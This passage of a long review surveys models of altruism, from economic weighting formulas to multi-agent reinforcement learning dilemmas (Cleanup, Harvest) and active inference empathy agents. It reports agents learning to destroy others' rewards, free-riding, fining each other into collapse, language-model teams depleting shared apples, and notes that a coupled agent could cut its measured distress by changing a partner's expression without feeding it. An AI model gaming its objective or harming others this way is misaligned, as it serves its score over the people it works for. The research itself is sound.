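Only half of her total comes from her own enjoyment of the food, so his weight of 0.8 on her total puts a weight of less than 0.8 on her enjoyment. Solving for both totals together, he puts one third of the weight on his own enjoyment and two thirds on hers, while she puts five sixths on her own. His favourite level of spice is then about 0.06 and hers is 0.01, and the couple should choose a level in between.

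Applying the same weights to private enjoyment alone gives a different dinner. His favourite spice level falls to about 0.016 and hers rises to 0.25, so he argues for almost no spice although he likes it, and she argues for a fair amount although she dislikes it. Nesting removes this reversal because each of them also counts the other's wish to please. Someone who measured the weights using one formula and applied them in the other would choose the wrong restaurant.

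### A grandmother, her son and his daughter

The same choice arises between generations, where it affects how much people leave to their descendants. Galperti and Strulovici (2017), in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, study people who care about the total wellbeing of every later generation, and care about each one directly. Their main formula is

U₀ = u(c₀) + αG(U₁) + α²G(U₂) + α³G(U₃) + …

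The present generation gets satisfaction u(c₀) from its own consumption. U₁ is the total wellbeing of its children, U₂ that of its grandchildren, and so on. The number α, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight given to each successive generation, and G converts a descendant's wellbeing into satisfaction for the present generation.

If α = 0.5 and G halves its input, a grandmother puts a weight of 0.25 on her son's total and 0.125 on her granddaughter's. The son also puts 0.25 on his daughter's total, so the grandmother cares about the girl both directly and through him. Her weight on the girl's own consumption is therefore 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.1875.

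This leads to a family disagreement. Suppose the son could make a bequest that costs him 1 unit of pleasure and brings his daughter 2. He counts her gain as 0.5, so he refuses. His mother counts his loss as 0.25 and her granddaughter's gain as 0.375, so she thinks he should do it. But she would also have refused in his place, because she uses the same formula.

Economists call this pattern present bias. People are more reluctant to give something up now than to have someone give it up later, and plans made by one generation don't suit the next. Economists often treat this bias as a form of irrationality, but Galperti and Strulovici derive it from the assumption that each generation cares directly about all those that follow. The bias disappears if the grandmother cares about the girl only through her son, because she then sees the trade between him and the girl exactly as he does.

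Fels and Zeckhauser had found a related limit. They call a generation perfectly altruistic if it weighs itself against its successor just as it would weigh any two successive generations. The grandmother isn't perfectly altruistic, because her son counts a quarter as much as she does, while her granddaughter counts three quarters as much as her son. Fels and Zeckhauser prove that perfect altruism is impossible for generations that care directly about the totals of all later ones. The formula has a meaningful solution only if each generation gives itself some extra weight.

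A planner who wants to be fair to all these generations might add up their totals. Galperti and Strulovici find it generally difficult to do this without making the planner's plans inconsistent too. The exception is when G multiplies by a constant, as it does here. If the planner weights each generation's total half as much as the one before, the weights on each generation's own consumption are 1, 0.75, 0.5625 and so on. Each is three quarters of the last, so the planner has no reason to revise the plan as time passes.

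### Adding up everyone's total

Within a single generation, a planner who adds up totals can count the same pleasure more than once. Suppose that Ann and Bea each put 0.5 on Cleo, who again cares only about herself, and that neither cares about the other. The sum is

V(Ann) + V(Bea) + V(Cleo) = v(Ann) + v(Bea) + 2v(Cleo)

Cleo's private value counts twice in the sum because she has friends whose happiness depends on hers. If the planner can give 15 units of pleasure to Ann or 10 to Cleo, helping Ann raises the sum by 15 and helping Cleo raises it by 20, so Cleo gets the help. A hermit's pleasure counts only once. When two partners each put a weight of 0.5 on the other's happiness, their pleasure counts twice, and at a weight of 0.9 it counts ten times.

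Restricting people's altruism to private values, as Bell and Keeney recommend, would not help in Cleo's case. Her total equals her private value, so Ann's and Bea's formulas would stay the same. The planner has to add up the private values instead.

Weights that sum to one produce a different unfairness. For the couple choosing a restaurant, the sum of the two totals contains half of his enjoyment and one and a half times hers. The planner therefore gives his taste a third of the weight of hers, mostly because he cares so much about her.

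Other people's concern should sometimes be counted, though. Bergstrom (1970) points out in *A Scandinavian Consensus Solution for Efficient Income Distribution Among Nonmalevolent Consumers* that if two people care about a third, a gift from one of them benefits the other too, which makes the third person's income like a public good. Suppose giving Cleo 1 unit of pleasure takes 0.8 units from whoever gives it. Ann and Bea would each gain 0.5 from the gift, so neither will give it alone. If they split it, each gives up 0.4 and gains 0.5. A planner who ignored their feelings would still see that the gift raises the sum of private pleasures, but not that both donors would agree to it. Their feelings therefore belong in a calculation of who would contribute to what, though they are harder to justify in deciding whose suffering matters more.

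Concern for others can also mislead people when it covers only part of the others' wellbeing. Simon and colleagues retell a 2006 example from Bergstrom about a couple choosing between two apartments. Say the larger one costs 800 more a month, split equally, and the extra enjoyment is worth 300 to each partner. Each would then lose 100 by taking it. But if each also gives the other's enjoyment a weight of 0.5, each counts a gain of 450 against a cost of 400, and they sign the lease. Their mistake is to count the other's enjoyment but not the other's share of the rent. When they count both, each adds half of the other's loss to their own, for a total loss of 150, and they turn the larger apartment down.

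### Caring without asking

Paternalistic altruism ignores the other person's preferences. A paternalistic father cares how many vegetables his son eats, whether or not the boy likes them, while a non-paternalistic father cares how the boy values his dinner. Both sides in the argument over double counting are non-paternalistic by this definition, although Simon and colleagues think that counting the whole of someone's value is closer to the spirit of non-paternalism.

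Even a non-paternalistic formula needs numbers for the other person's happiness, and the common unit that Edgeworth had to assume is still missing. Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, try to do without it. They describe the father by a rule that takes in the son's ranking of the options and returns the ranking the father will act on:

father's ranking = A(son's ranking)

A conformist father adopts whatever ranking his son has, and a contrarian father reverses it. A paternalist father keeps the same ranking whatever his son wants. Dziewulski and Woźny use the same rule for an egocentric father, so their description doesn't distinguish a father who insists on vegetables for his son's health from one who just likes vegetables.

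The Borda rule, for example, adds up ranks. Suppose the father privately prefers pasta, then soup, then salad, and the son prefers soup, then salad, then pasta. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, soup gets five, pasta four and salad three, so the father makes soup. The rule needs no measure of pleasure, but it treats every step in a ranking as equally important, even though the son might hate pasta and barely distinguish the other two.

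To define altruism, Dziewulski and Woźny start with the father's core preferences, the ones he follows when his son doesn't mind either way. One father is more altruistic than another if the son, whatever his tastes, would always prefer the first father's choices. An altruist is anyone who is more altruistic than a father who always follows his own core preferences. They prove that being an altruist is equivalent to obeying the Pareto principle, which here means that when father and son agree on which option is better, the father chooses it. Among altruists with the same core preferences, the more altruistic one departs further from them.

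This condition is easy to meet, since a father who always pleases himself also goes along with his son whenever they agree. Comparing two fathers is more informative, and an observer can in principle do so from their choices alone. Dziewulski and Woźny's father also responds to his son's actual preferences, whereas Galperti and Strulovici assume that a grandmother judges her descendants' wellbeing by her own.

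They leave for later the case where the son also cares about his father. Each person's ranking then again depends on the other's, even without any numbers. If the father is a conformist and the son a contrarian, the only ranking that fits them both is one in which every dish is equally good. If both are conformists, any ranking fits, so they will agree about dinner, but nothing determines what they should eat.

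## Rewarding learning agents for what others receive

Unlike Romeo and the grandmother, a program that learns by reinforcement doesn't know in advance what each choice would do for everyone. It tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. Researchers who want several such programs to cooperate can include the others' rewards in each program's own reward and let it learn which actions help. They test these programs in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so.

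### Cleaning a river and picking apples

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used two games that researchers still build on. In both, five agents move around a small grid for 1,000 steps, and each sees only the squares near it. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats. It can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from another agent and 1 from the shooter.

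In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a river elsewhere on the map is fairly clean. Waste keeps appearing in the river, and once it covers 40% of the water, no apples grow. An agent earns no reward for cleaning, and by going to the river it gives up apples it could have eaten meanwhile. The agents that stayed in the field eat many of the new ones.

In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. An empty spot with at least three apples nearby has a 5% chance per step of growing another, so regrowth takes 20 steps on average. With one apple nearby it takes 200 steps on average, and with none the spot stays bare until the game ends. Whoever eats the last apple in a patch gains 1 point, but the group loses every apple the patch would have produced.

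Selfish learners do badly in both games because eating brings immediate reward, while cleaning or holding back brings reward later and mostly to others. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020), selfish agents at first fined one another constantly. They soon learned to stop but never learned to cooperate, and in Cleanup their groups ended with an average total of −10 points.

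*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measures the temptation to overharvest in a two-agent version of Harvest, where the beam stuns instead of fining. When both agents held back, each averaged about 0.3 points per step. When both stunned each other and stripped the trees, each got 0.06. But when only one agent did this, it got 0.9 and its partner got −0.01. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by stunning and overharvesting, whether or not the other holds back.

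More capable agents still run into the problem. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on harder versions of both games. Each team was five copies of one model, which had five attempts to work out the hidden rules. In the river game, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and in the apple game every team eventually exhausted the apples. In teams that mixed models, one cooperative agent kept the river game going by giving up some of its own score, but could not keep the apples from running out. Even the strongest model, which discussed the dilemma in its notes, ended up depleting the apples or being exploited.

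### Penalties for having less and for having more

Hughes and colleagues adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain why people dislike unequal outcomes. It subtracts one penalty when an agent has less than others and another when it has more:

U = *r* − *p*(behind) × average of max(*e*′ − *e*, 0) − *p*(ahead) × average of max(*e* − *e*′, 0)

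Here *r* is the agent's reward at this step, *e* is a running score of its recent rewards, and *e*′ is the same score for another agent. The averages run over all the other agents. The running score is necessary because agents eat at different moments. If the formula compared single steps, an agent would count as ahead whenever it happened to be the one chewing. The score is updated by

*e* now = *d* × *e* one step ago + *r*

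with *d* a little below 1. At *d* = 0.9, for example, an apple from ten steps ago still counts as 0.35.

Each penalty worked mainly in one game. The penalty for being ahead helped in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five came to clean regularly. Cleaning directly reduces this penalty because it grows apples for the agents that have fewer. The penalty for being behind didn't help in Cleanup, but in Harvest it improved results much more than the penalty for being ahead did, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined whoever was pulling ahead, which taught the others to eat more slowly.

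According to Hughes and colleagues, the penalties work as an early warning. Overeating may take hundreds of steps to strip the orchard, but it puts an agent ahead of the others immediately, so the penalty comes right away. As evidence, they report that the benefit disappeared when they delayed the penalties.

Both solutions had drawbacks. The groups in Harvest lost a great deal of reward to fines. In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead worked only if most of the group had it, because if only a few agents had it, selfish agents could take advantage of them.

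### Gaining by making someone else worse off

The penalty for being behind can also reward destruction. Suppose one agent has 5 points, another has 10, and *p*(behind) is 0.6. The first agent scores 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2. If it destroys five of the other's points, the gap disappears and its score rises to 5, although neither agent has gained any points. Philosophers call this levelling down. The first agent would benefit even if it had to give up 1.5 of its own points to do this, since it would still score 2.6.

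Hughes and colleagues put two learning agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and gave the poorer agent a button that removed all the apples the richer one hadn't yet eaten. The poorer agent gained nothing by pressing it. Selfish agents didn't press the button, but agents penalized for receiving less than the other did.

The penalty for being ahead works better here if the agent can give points to the other. If the agent has 10 points, the other has 5, and the penalty is 0.6 per point ahead, the agent scores 7. Giving the other 2.5 points raises this to 7.5. If the agent can't give and the penalty is above 1 per point, it scores highest by throwing away the points it has beyond the other's total.

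One defence of the penalty for being behind is that people also dislike being behind, which gives them a reason to punish cheats. The students who paid to take tokens from an unfair divider may have been acting on this dislike. In Harvest, the same motive protected the trees. However, the formula makes an agent fine whoever is ahead, even if the one ahead has done nothing wrong. Agents can also fine each other too much. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of seven with these penalties in a version of Harvest, and the groups averaged −1,935 points. Only fines can produce a total that negative. The result varied enormously between training runs, so it shows that a collapse can happen but is weaker evidence of how often it does.

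### A target ratio between own and others' reward

McKee and colleagues took a different formula from social psychology, where "social value orientation" means a person's preferred split between themselves and others. They describe a split by an angle:

θ = arctan(average of the others' rewards / own reward)

At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets the same as the others do on average, and at 90° it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward for missing it:

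U = *r* − *s* × |target − θ|

where *s* sets how much a miss matters. If an agent with a target of 45° has 10 points and the others average 5, the angle is about 27°, so it misses by 18°.

The angle depends only on the ratio, so the second term is the same for one apple each as for a hundred apples each. It can also reward levelling down. If an agent has 5 points and the other has 10, the angle is 63°, and destroying five of the other's points brings it to 45°.

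Earlier studies had usually given every agent the same preference. McKee and colleagues compared such uniform populations with mixed ones, in which each of 30 agents had its own target. They drew five agents at random for each game. Their version of Harvest had separate patches of trees. The table gives the average total reward, with equality in brackets, where 1 means all agents received the same reward.

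| Population | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The mixed population with an average of 75° did best in Cleanup by a wide margin, and shared the apples far more equally than the uniform altruists. McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the gain may come from the angle rather than the mixture. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixing made little difference in Cleanup, and the difference in Harvest was small compared with the variation between runs.

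### Agents that stop doing their own job

In the uniformly altruistic groups, every agent had a target of 90°, so each did best on the term for that target when the others got all the apples. But some agents had to eat them. Most agents learned to serve the group, while a few learned to take the apples. The group's total looked good, but it didn't show how unevenly the apples were divided.

This is a form of the lazy-agent problem, which arises when agents learn from a shared reward. If five agents each receive the average of all five rewards, an agent that eats an apple gets 0.2, and so does an agent that stands still while another eats one. An agent can't tell from its reward which of these happened, so it may never learn to do its own job. Telling them apart gets harder as the group grows.

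*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports that in a two-agent version of Cleanup, pairs that learned from their average reward ended with one cleaner and one free rider in all ten training runs. Selfish pairs divided the work the same way but collected less.

Division of labour is fine under shared reward if only the total matters. The cleaner's objective counts the apples the other agent eats, so by its own standard the cleaner is doing well. But the specialists in McKee and colleagues' populations kept to their roles whoever they played with, so if five cleaners were drawn into the same group, nobody would eat the apples.

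The total can also favour an outcome that few people would call cooperation. In the two-agent Harvest measurements, the pair collected 0.6 points per step when both held back and 0.89 when one stunned the other and took the apples. If those were the only two options, an agent that maximized the sum would choose the second, even if it were the one stunned.

### Gifts between selfish agents

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, looked for a way to get cooperation without giving any agent a stake in the others' rewards. Their agents stay selfish but can hand over some of what they earn. With *N* agents, gifts change an agent's payoff by

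−(own gift) + (sum of the others' gifts) / (*N* − 1)

These changes add up to zero across the group, so gifts only move reward around.

The gifting experiments mainly used the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt or to forage for mushrooms. In the medium-risk version, hunting together gives each player 2 points, foraging gives 1 whatever the other does, and hunting alone gives −6. A selfish player should hunt only if the other is more than 87.5% likely to hunt. Learners that start by acting at random hunt far less often than that, so they usually end up foraging.

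When Wang and colleagues let each player give away 10 points, the share of training runs that ended with both players hunting rose from 8.6% to 21.4%. When hunting alone scored −10, the share rose from 0% to 19%, but when it scored −2, the share fell slightly, from 25.4% to 22%. So gifts helped when hunting was risky, but most runs still ended in foraging.

Wang and colleagues prove that in a game played once, giving nothing yields a higher payoff than giving something, whatever the others do. The players therefore give only while they are still experimenting, and have stopped by the time their behavior settles. The researchers explain the effect of gifts as a kind of insurance, because a gift of 10 turns the lone hunter's −6 into 4. That explanation seems incomplete, because the gift arrives whatever the receiver does, and a forager would have had 11. Gifts never change which action has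 the higher payoff against a given partner, so their benefit must come from how they change the course of learning.

Cleanup is also a harder problem than the Stag Hunt. Once both players in the Stag Hunt are hunting the stag, neither gains by switching. In Cleanup, an agent gains by leaving others to clean the river even when everyone else is cooperating, and temporarily encouraging cooperation during training wouldn't remove that incentive.

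### Altruism and fairness in one formula

The failures so far suggest two requirements. An agent's score should always rise when another agent gains, so that destruction never pays, and it should rise more when the gain goes to whoever has less. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* meets both with a formula that economists already used:

U = [(1 − *a*) × ownᶠ + *a* × other'sᶠ]^(1/*f*)

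The weight *a* is the tied weight on the other, and *f* controls fairness. At *f* = 1 the score is the plain weighted sum, and lower values of *f* penalize inequality more. With *a* = 0.5, if the cleaner gets 2 apples and the free rider gets 18, the plain sum is 10, the same as if both had 10. At *f* = 0.2 the unequal split is worth only 6.8. In the levelling-down example, the same settings give 7.2 for 5 and 10, and destroying five of the other's points would lower the score to 5.

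The formula uses the rewards each agent collects in the rest of the game, whereas Hughes and colleagues used recent rewards. An agent that has just cleaned the river therefore gets credit for the apples that agents later collect.

The researchers trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. They set *a* to 0.7, so each agent weighted the other's reward more than twice as heavily as its own.

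| Objective | Total reward per 1,000 steps | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 120 | 0 of 10 |
| Shared average | 180 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 9 of 10 |

Both agents cleaned in six out of ten runs when the beam always worked. In Harvest, agents trained with the new formula collected 720 points, compared with 580 for those trained with the shared average, but each figure comes from a single training run. Equality fell sharply when the agent's own reward had very little weight. These comparisons all used two agents, so it is also unclear how well the design would work in larger groups.

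Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, start from a complaint about adding up rewards. A strict sum, they point out, might require a healthy person to donate a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. They add logarithms of the agents' expected long-run rewards instead:

U = log(own) + *a* × sum of log(each other agent's)

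With logarithms, going from 1 apple to 2 counts as much as going from 100 to 200. At *a* = 1, two agents do best when they maximize the product of their rewards. They would then prefer 7 apples each (a product of 49) to a split of 2 and 18 (a product of 36), giving up six apples in total for a fairer split. The logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, so the formula can't handle an agent whose fines exceed its apples unless the designer first shifts the reward scale.

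### Guessing what another agent received

All the designs that count others' rewards need those rewards as input. In a game, the designer can supply them because he or she wrote the rule that an apple is worth 1 point. Outside a game, a machine has no such signal to read.

Mohamed and colleagues try to do without access to other agents' rewards. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what happened next. It then applies the same prediction to what another agent saw and did, to estimate the reward it would have received in the other's place. The agent uses these estimates in the usual formulas, either in its reward or in the step that adjusts its behaviour.

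They compared two kinds of concern in Cleanup with five agents. Benevolence adds a multiple of the others' average outcome, while inequity aversion applies the two penalties.

| Objective | Source of others' rewards | Total reward | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | None | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolence | True rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Estimates | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 964 | 96 |
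| Inequity aversion | Estimates plus look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

The benevolent agents with access to the true rewards produced the most but shared it least equally. The two poorest of these agents did 96% of the cleaning. In the last row, all five agents ate and cleaned about equally.

The look-ahead probably explains most of the gain in the last row, since it would be surprising if guessing others' rewards worked better than knowing them. The look-ahead adds the rewards that an agent in the other's position could expect later. Without it, a cleaner seems far behind an agent that has just eaten, and a strong penalty for being ahead makes agents stop eating. Adding the look-ahead roughly doubled what these agents produced. But when each agent could see only part of the map, the look-ahead gave wrong estimates of the others' positions, and production fell to zero. This did not happen to the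 benevolent agents that used estimates.

Estimates did less well in Harvest. Benevolent agents collected 416 points with estimates and 657 with true rewards, compared with 211 for selfish agents. One agent took about 560 of the 657. A control group, whose agents ignored one another but had their own rewards rescaled, collected 302, and its poorest member was better off than the poorest member of any group with a social term. Some of the apparent benefit of caring in this game may therefore come from rescaling the rewards.

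### Another's reward as its welfare

The estimates are accurate because every agent in the game has the same reward rule. Mohamed and colleagues also gave two of the five agents in Cleanup a reward of 2 points per apple. The other agents, judging by their own experience, still valued those apples at 1 point. This error did no visible harm, but agents that could see the true rewards didn't give the two any more apples either, so the test couldn't measure how much harm such an error might do.

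An agent that uses a model of its own reward to estimate what others gain can be wrong when their rewards come from different events. For example, a household robot rewarded for keeping its battery charged would estimate that a person gains nothing from eating toast and a good deal from standing near a socket. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't cover such cases. They suggest that an agent could begin with its own reward model and correct it by watching what others do.

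A designer might reply that an agent needs the other's reward only during training, and can then use what it learned when it plays with people. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, offer some support for this. They trained agents to play Coins, in which picking up any coin earns 1 point, but picking up one of the other player's colour also deducts 2 points from that player. Agents with a target angle of 45° learned to leave the other's coins alone. When 101 people then played with several agents, they rated these agents as warmer than the selfish ones and preferred them as partners. The preference held even when half of the agents' moves were random.

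The habit carried over because the people were playing for the same points as the agents, worth ten cents each to them. The researchers had decided what counted as good for a player and told both the people and the agents. A robot that trained with other robots would likewise learn to protect whatever its designers rewarded its partners for. It would help the woman only as far as those rewards matched what is good for her.

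## Active inference agents that count a partner's expected free energy

In active inference, a theory that grew out of neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, an agent has a model of the world and represents the observations it prefers as ones it expects to make. It then acts to bring them about. These preferences take the place of the numerical rewards that a designer would otherwise attach to events. To care about someone else, the agent can score its plans by that person's expectations as well as its own.

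### Preferences written as expectations

An active inference agent never sees the full state of the world. *Model Reduction Through Progressive Latent Space Pruning in Deep Active Inference* gives the example of a robot vacuum that can't know the shape of a room because a large piece of furniture blocks its view. The agent therefore keeps beliefs about what it can't see, and models how its actions change the world and what it would then observe.

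An observation is surprising if the model gave it a low probability. Free energy is a quantity the agent can calculate that is never smaller than this surprise. The agent can lower free energy by revising its beliefs or by acting to get the observations it expects.

When it plans, the agent minimizes expected free energy, G. Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022), in *Interactive Inference*, divide G into two parts:

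G(plan) = gap between predicted and preferred observations + expected uncertainty of the observations

The gap is the sum, over all possible observations, of

predicted probability × log₂(predicted probability / preferred probability)

Suppose the household robot prefers to see the woman eating, and this preference is encoded as a 90% expectation. If it makes toast, it predicts that she will eat with 90% probability, so the gap between prediction and preference is zero. If it reheats yesterday's soup, she is only 50% likely to eat, and the gap is 0.74 bits. If it makes the toast but waits in a dark hall, where its camera is equally likely to register "eating" or "not eating" whatever she does, the gap is again 0.74 bits, and the uncertainty about what she is doing adds another bit. The robot therefore goes into the kitchen to look.

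Writing preferences as expectations can penalize guaranteed success. A dinner she was certain to eat would score 0.15 bits, slightly worse than the toast, because the robot expects her to refuse one dinner in ten. A designer who wants reliable success has to set the expectation of success very close to 100%.

### A score that includes the partner

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, give the agent a second score, for how the plan turns out for its partner, and blend the two:

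G(social) = (1 − λ) × G(self) + λ × G(other)

Here λ is a tied weight on the partner, between 0 and 1.

To work out either score, the agent has to predict its partner's move. The simplest version of its theory-of-mind module assumes the partner tends to choose whatever benefits it most, given how often the agent has cooperated so far. The learning version keeps many guesses about the partner. Each guess specifies how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it responds to the agent's earlier moves, how consistent its choices are, and its λ. After every round, the agent uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the guesses that predicted the partner's move. While the guesses still make conflicting predictions, the agent relies more on the simple version. It also favors actions that it expects to reveal more about the partner's λ.

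Albarracin and colleagues tested these agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both agents simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each pair played 100 rounds, planning one round ahead, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. The table shows how often both agents cooperated when they had the same λ.

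| λ of both agents | With learning | Without learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.40 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.50 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

### Working out the threshold by hand

The payoffs explain why cooperation starts where it does. Suppose an agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability *p*. If the agent cooperates, it expects 3*p* points for itself and 5 − 2*p* for its partner. If it defects, it expects 1 + 4*p* for itself and 1 − *p* for its partner. Cooperating therefore costs the agent 1 + *p* and gives the partner an extra 4 − *p*. The blended advantage of cooperating is

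λ(4 − *p*) − (1 − λ)(1 + *p*) = 5λ − *p* − 1

This is positive when λ is above (1 + *p*)/5. The threshold is 0.2 if the partner is sure to defect and 0.4 if it is sure to cooperate.

So these agents need less concern to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. An agent that cooperates with a defector gives up 1 point and gives its partner 4, while one that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 and gives its partner 3. People showed the reverse pattern in the vegetable-collecting game, where they helped more if their partner had just helped them.

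Both ends of the range seem to appear in the results of two sets of runs, each pairing an agent with a partner whose λ was 0.7. In the first set, both cooperated in 49% of rounds when the agent's λ was 0.20 and in 73% when it was 0.25. In the second, they did so in 2% of rounds at 0.20, 12% at 0.30 and 47% at 0.40. With β = 4, the noisily rational rule gives almost exactly these numbers if the agents expected defection in the first set and cooperation in the second. If so, the agents that wrongly expected their partner to defect cooperated more.

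The formula also gives a reason to doubt one of the researchers' explanations. In the runs that reached 47%, learning about the partner raised mutual cooperation to 53%, and Albarracin and colleagues suggest that recognizing a cooperative partner helps near the threshold. But a higher *p* makes cooperating less attractive to an agent that plans one round ahead. Perhaps the learning agents were slightly less sure that their partner would cooperate, or the credit for gaining information made cooperating more attractive. The researchers have not yet tested the effect of that credit separately.

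### Prediction without concern

In another experiment, Albarracin and colleagues compared agents with and without concern for their partner. Two agents with λ = 0 never both cooperated, whether or not they could learn about each other. Two agents with the same learning ability and λ = 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. The researchers conclude that prediction alone doesn't produce cooperation.

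The payoffs guarantee this result for agents that plan one round ahead. At λ = 0, the advantage of cooperating is −(1 + *p*), which is negative whatever the agent predicts.

Agents can cooperate more when they plan further ahead. Albarracin and colleagues paired agents that had a λ of 0.3 with a tit-for-tat player, which copies its opponent's last move. The agents cooperated in 47% of rounds when they planned one round ahead and in 95% when they planned two. A completely selfish agent planning two rounds ahead would have the same reason to cooperate. If tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6 points, while cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8. The selfish agent therefore cooperates now, and because it makes a new plan every round, it keeps putting off the defection. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that patient self-interest may explain some of the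 cooperation they attribute to λ.

But planning ahead doesn't always help. When an agent with a λ of 0.4 planned three rounds ahead against a one-round planner with the same λ, mutual cooperation fell from 53% to 46%. The partner responded little to the agent's last move, so cooperating now brought the agent almost no later benefit.

### Is the free energy doing any work?

In these experiments, G(self) and G(other) are just each agent's expected payoff with a minus sign. Neither includes a term for the gap between predicted and preferred observations. Apart from the credit for information, the blended score is the same weighted sum, with tied weights, that researchers fit to people's choices in money games. The results are therefore evidence about weighted payoffs, and they don't favour active inference over any other way of building an agent.

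Albarracin and colleagues agree that any design that separates prediction from valuation should give similar results, but they argue that active inference supplies a "common currency". The agent's preferences, its partner's welfare and the value of learning about the partner are all measured as expected free energy, so one score can weigh them against each other. The designer of a reinforcement learner would have to add an exploration bonus and a term for the other agent separately.

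This would be an advantage if the preferences were probabilities, because missing a preferred observation and being uncertain would then both be measured in bits. But the experiments add information to game points. If the designer counted the same payoffs in cents instead of dollars, they would be a hundred times larger and the information would hardly matter. Even with common units, someone has to choose λ, and Edgeworth's problem of comparing two individuals remains.

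### Making way for others and sharing a goal

*Active Inference With Empathy Mechanism for Socially Behaved Artificial Agents* (Matsumura, Esaki and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to mobile robots that have to get past one another. According to Albarracin and colleagues, each robot uses its own model to simulate the other's perspective, and can choose actions that lower the other's expected free energy. With two robots, the empathic one shortened the other's journey by 13.7% and left 25.8% more space between them, but lengthened its own journey by 8.2%. If each would otherwise have travelled 100 metres, the empathic robot travelled 8.2 metres further to save the other 13.7 metres, which is worthwhile for any *w* above 0.6 even if the extra space has no value.

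Agents can also take extra steps to help each other without giving any weight to the other's expected free energy. In a simulation by Maisto and colleagues, two agents move through a maze and succeed only if they press the same button, red or blue. The leader knows which button is right, and the follower has to infer it from the leader's movements. The leader's shortest route takes three moves, but the first two are the same for both buttons. A longer route takes five moves and points towards one button from the start. The leader takes the longer route, making two extra moves to inform its partner.

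The leader does this because it can't succeed alone. Its help would stop if the follower wanted something else, such as a rest. λ is unnecessary only while the two agents want the same thing.

### Sharing another's hunger

In Albarracin and colleagues' model, the agent takes the partner's outcome into account but does not share the partner's state. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built reinforcement learners that do share it, inspired by experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and at each step high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low. The game ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

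An agent's need, or drive, is the surprise of its energy state. Yoshida and Man give high energy a preferred probability of 95% and low energy 5%. Using natural logarithms, the drive is then 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. The coupled agent tries to reduce

D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Suppose the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy. If the agent eats, the total is 0.05 + 1.50 = 1.55. If it passes the food, the partner recovers but the agent risks running low, and the expected total is 0.37. The agent passes the food because that total is lower. If both are low, eating gives 1.55 and passing gives 3.02, so the agent feeds itself first. Without the coupling, it never gains by passing.

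The trained agents behaved much like this. Uncoupled agents rarely passed food, even when they could see how much energy their partner had. Coupled agents kept both themselves and their partners alive. Those that couldn't see their partner's energy passed food often and indiscriminately, while those that could see it passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low. Coupling also led to helping in two larger environments where agents had to carry the food. In one, an agent whose energy fell too low could not move until its partner fed it.

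The coupling is still a weighted sum, with a *w* of 0.5, but the weight now applies to a bodily need, which the agent may have to infer from outward signs. Yoshida and Man gave every agent the same fixed rule for turning its energy level into an "expression" made of five numbers. An agent learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied this to its partner's. In one environment, the best coupled agents kept both alive for about 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 340 for similar agents without coupling. Coupled agents that had not been trained to read expressions still lasted between 1,100 and 1,600 steps, which Yoshida and Man did not expect and have not yet explained.

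This works only between similar agents, as does estimating another agent's reward from one's own, so a robot might misread someone who smiles when she is exhausted. A coupled agent could also lower its own estimated distress by changing its partner's expression without feeding the partner, though the experiments didn't give agents that option.

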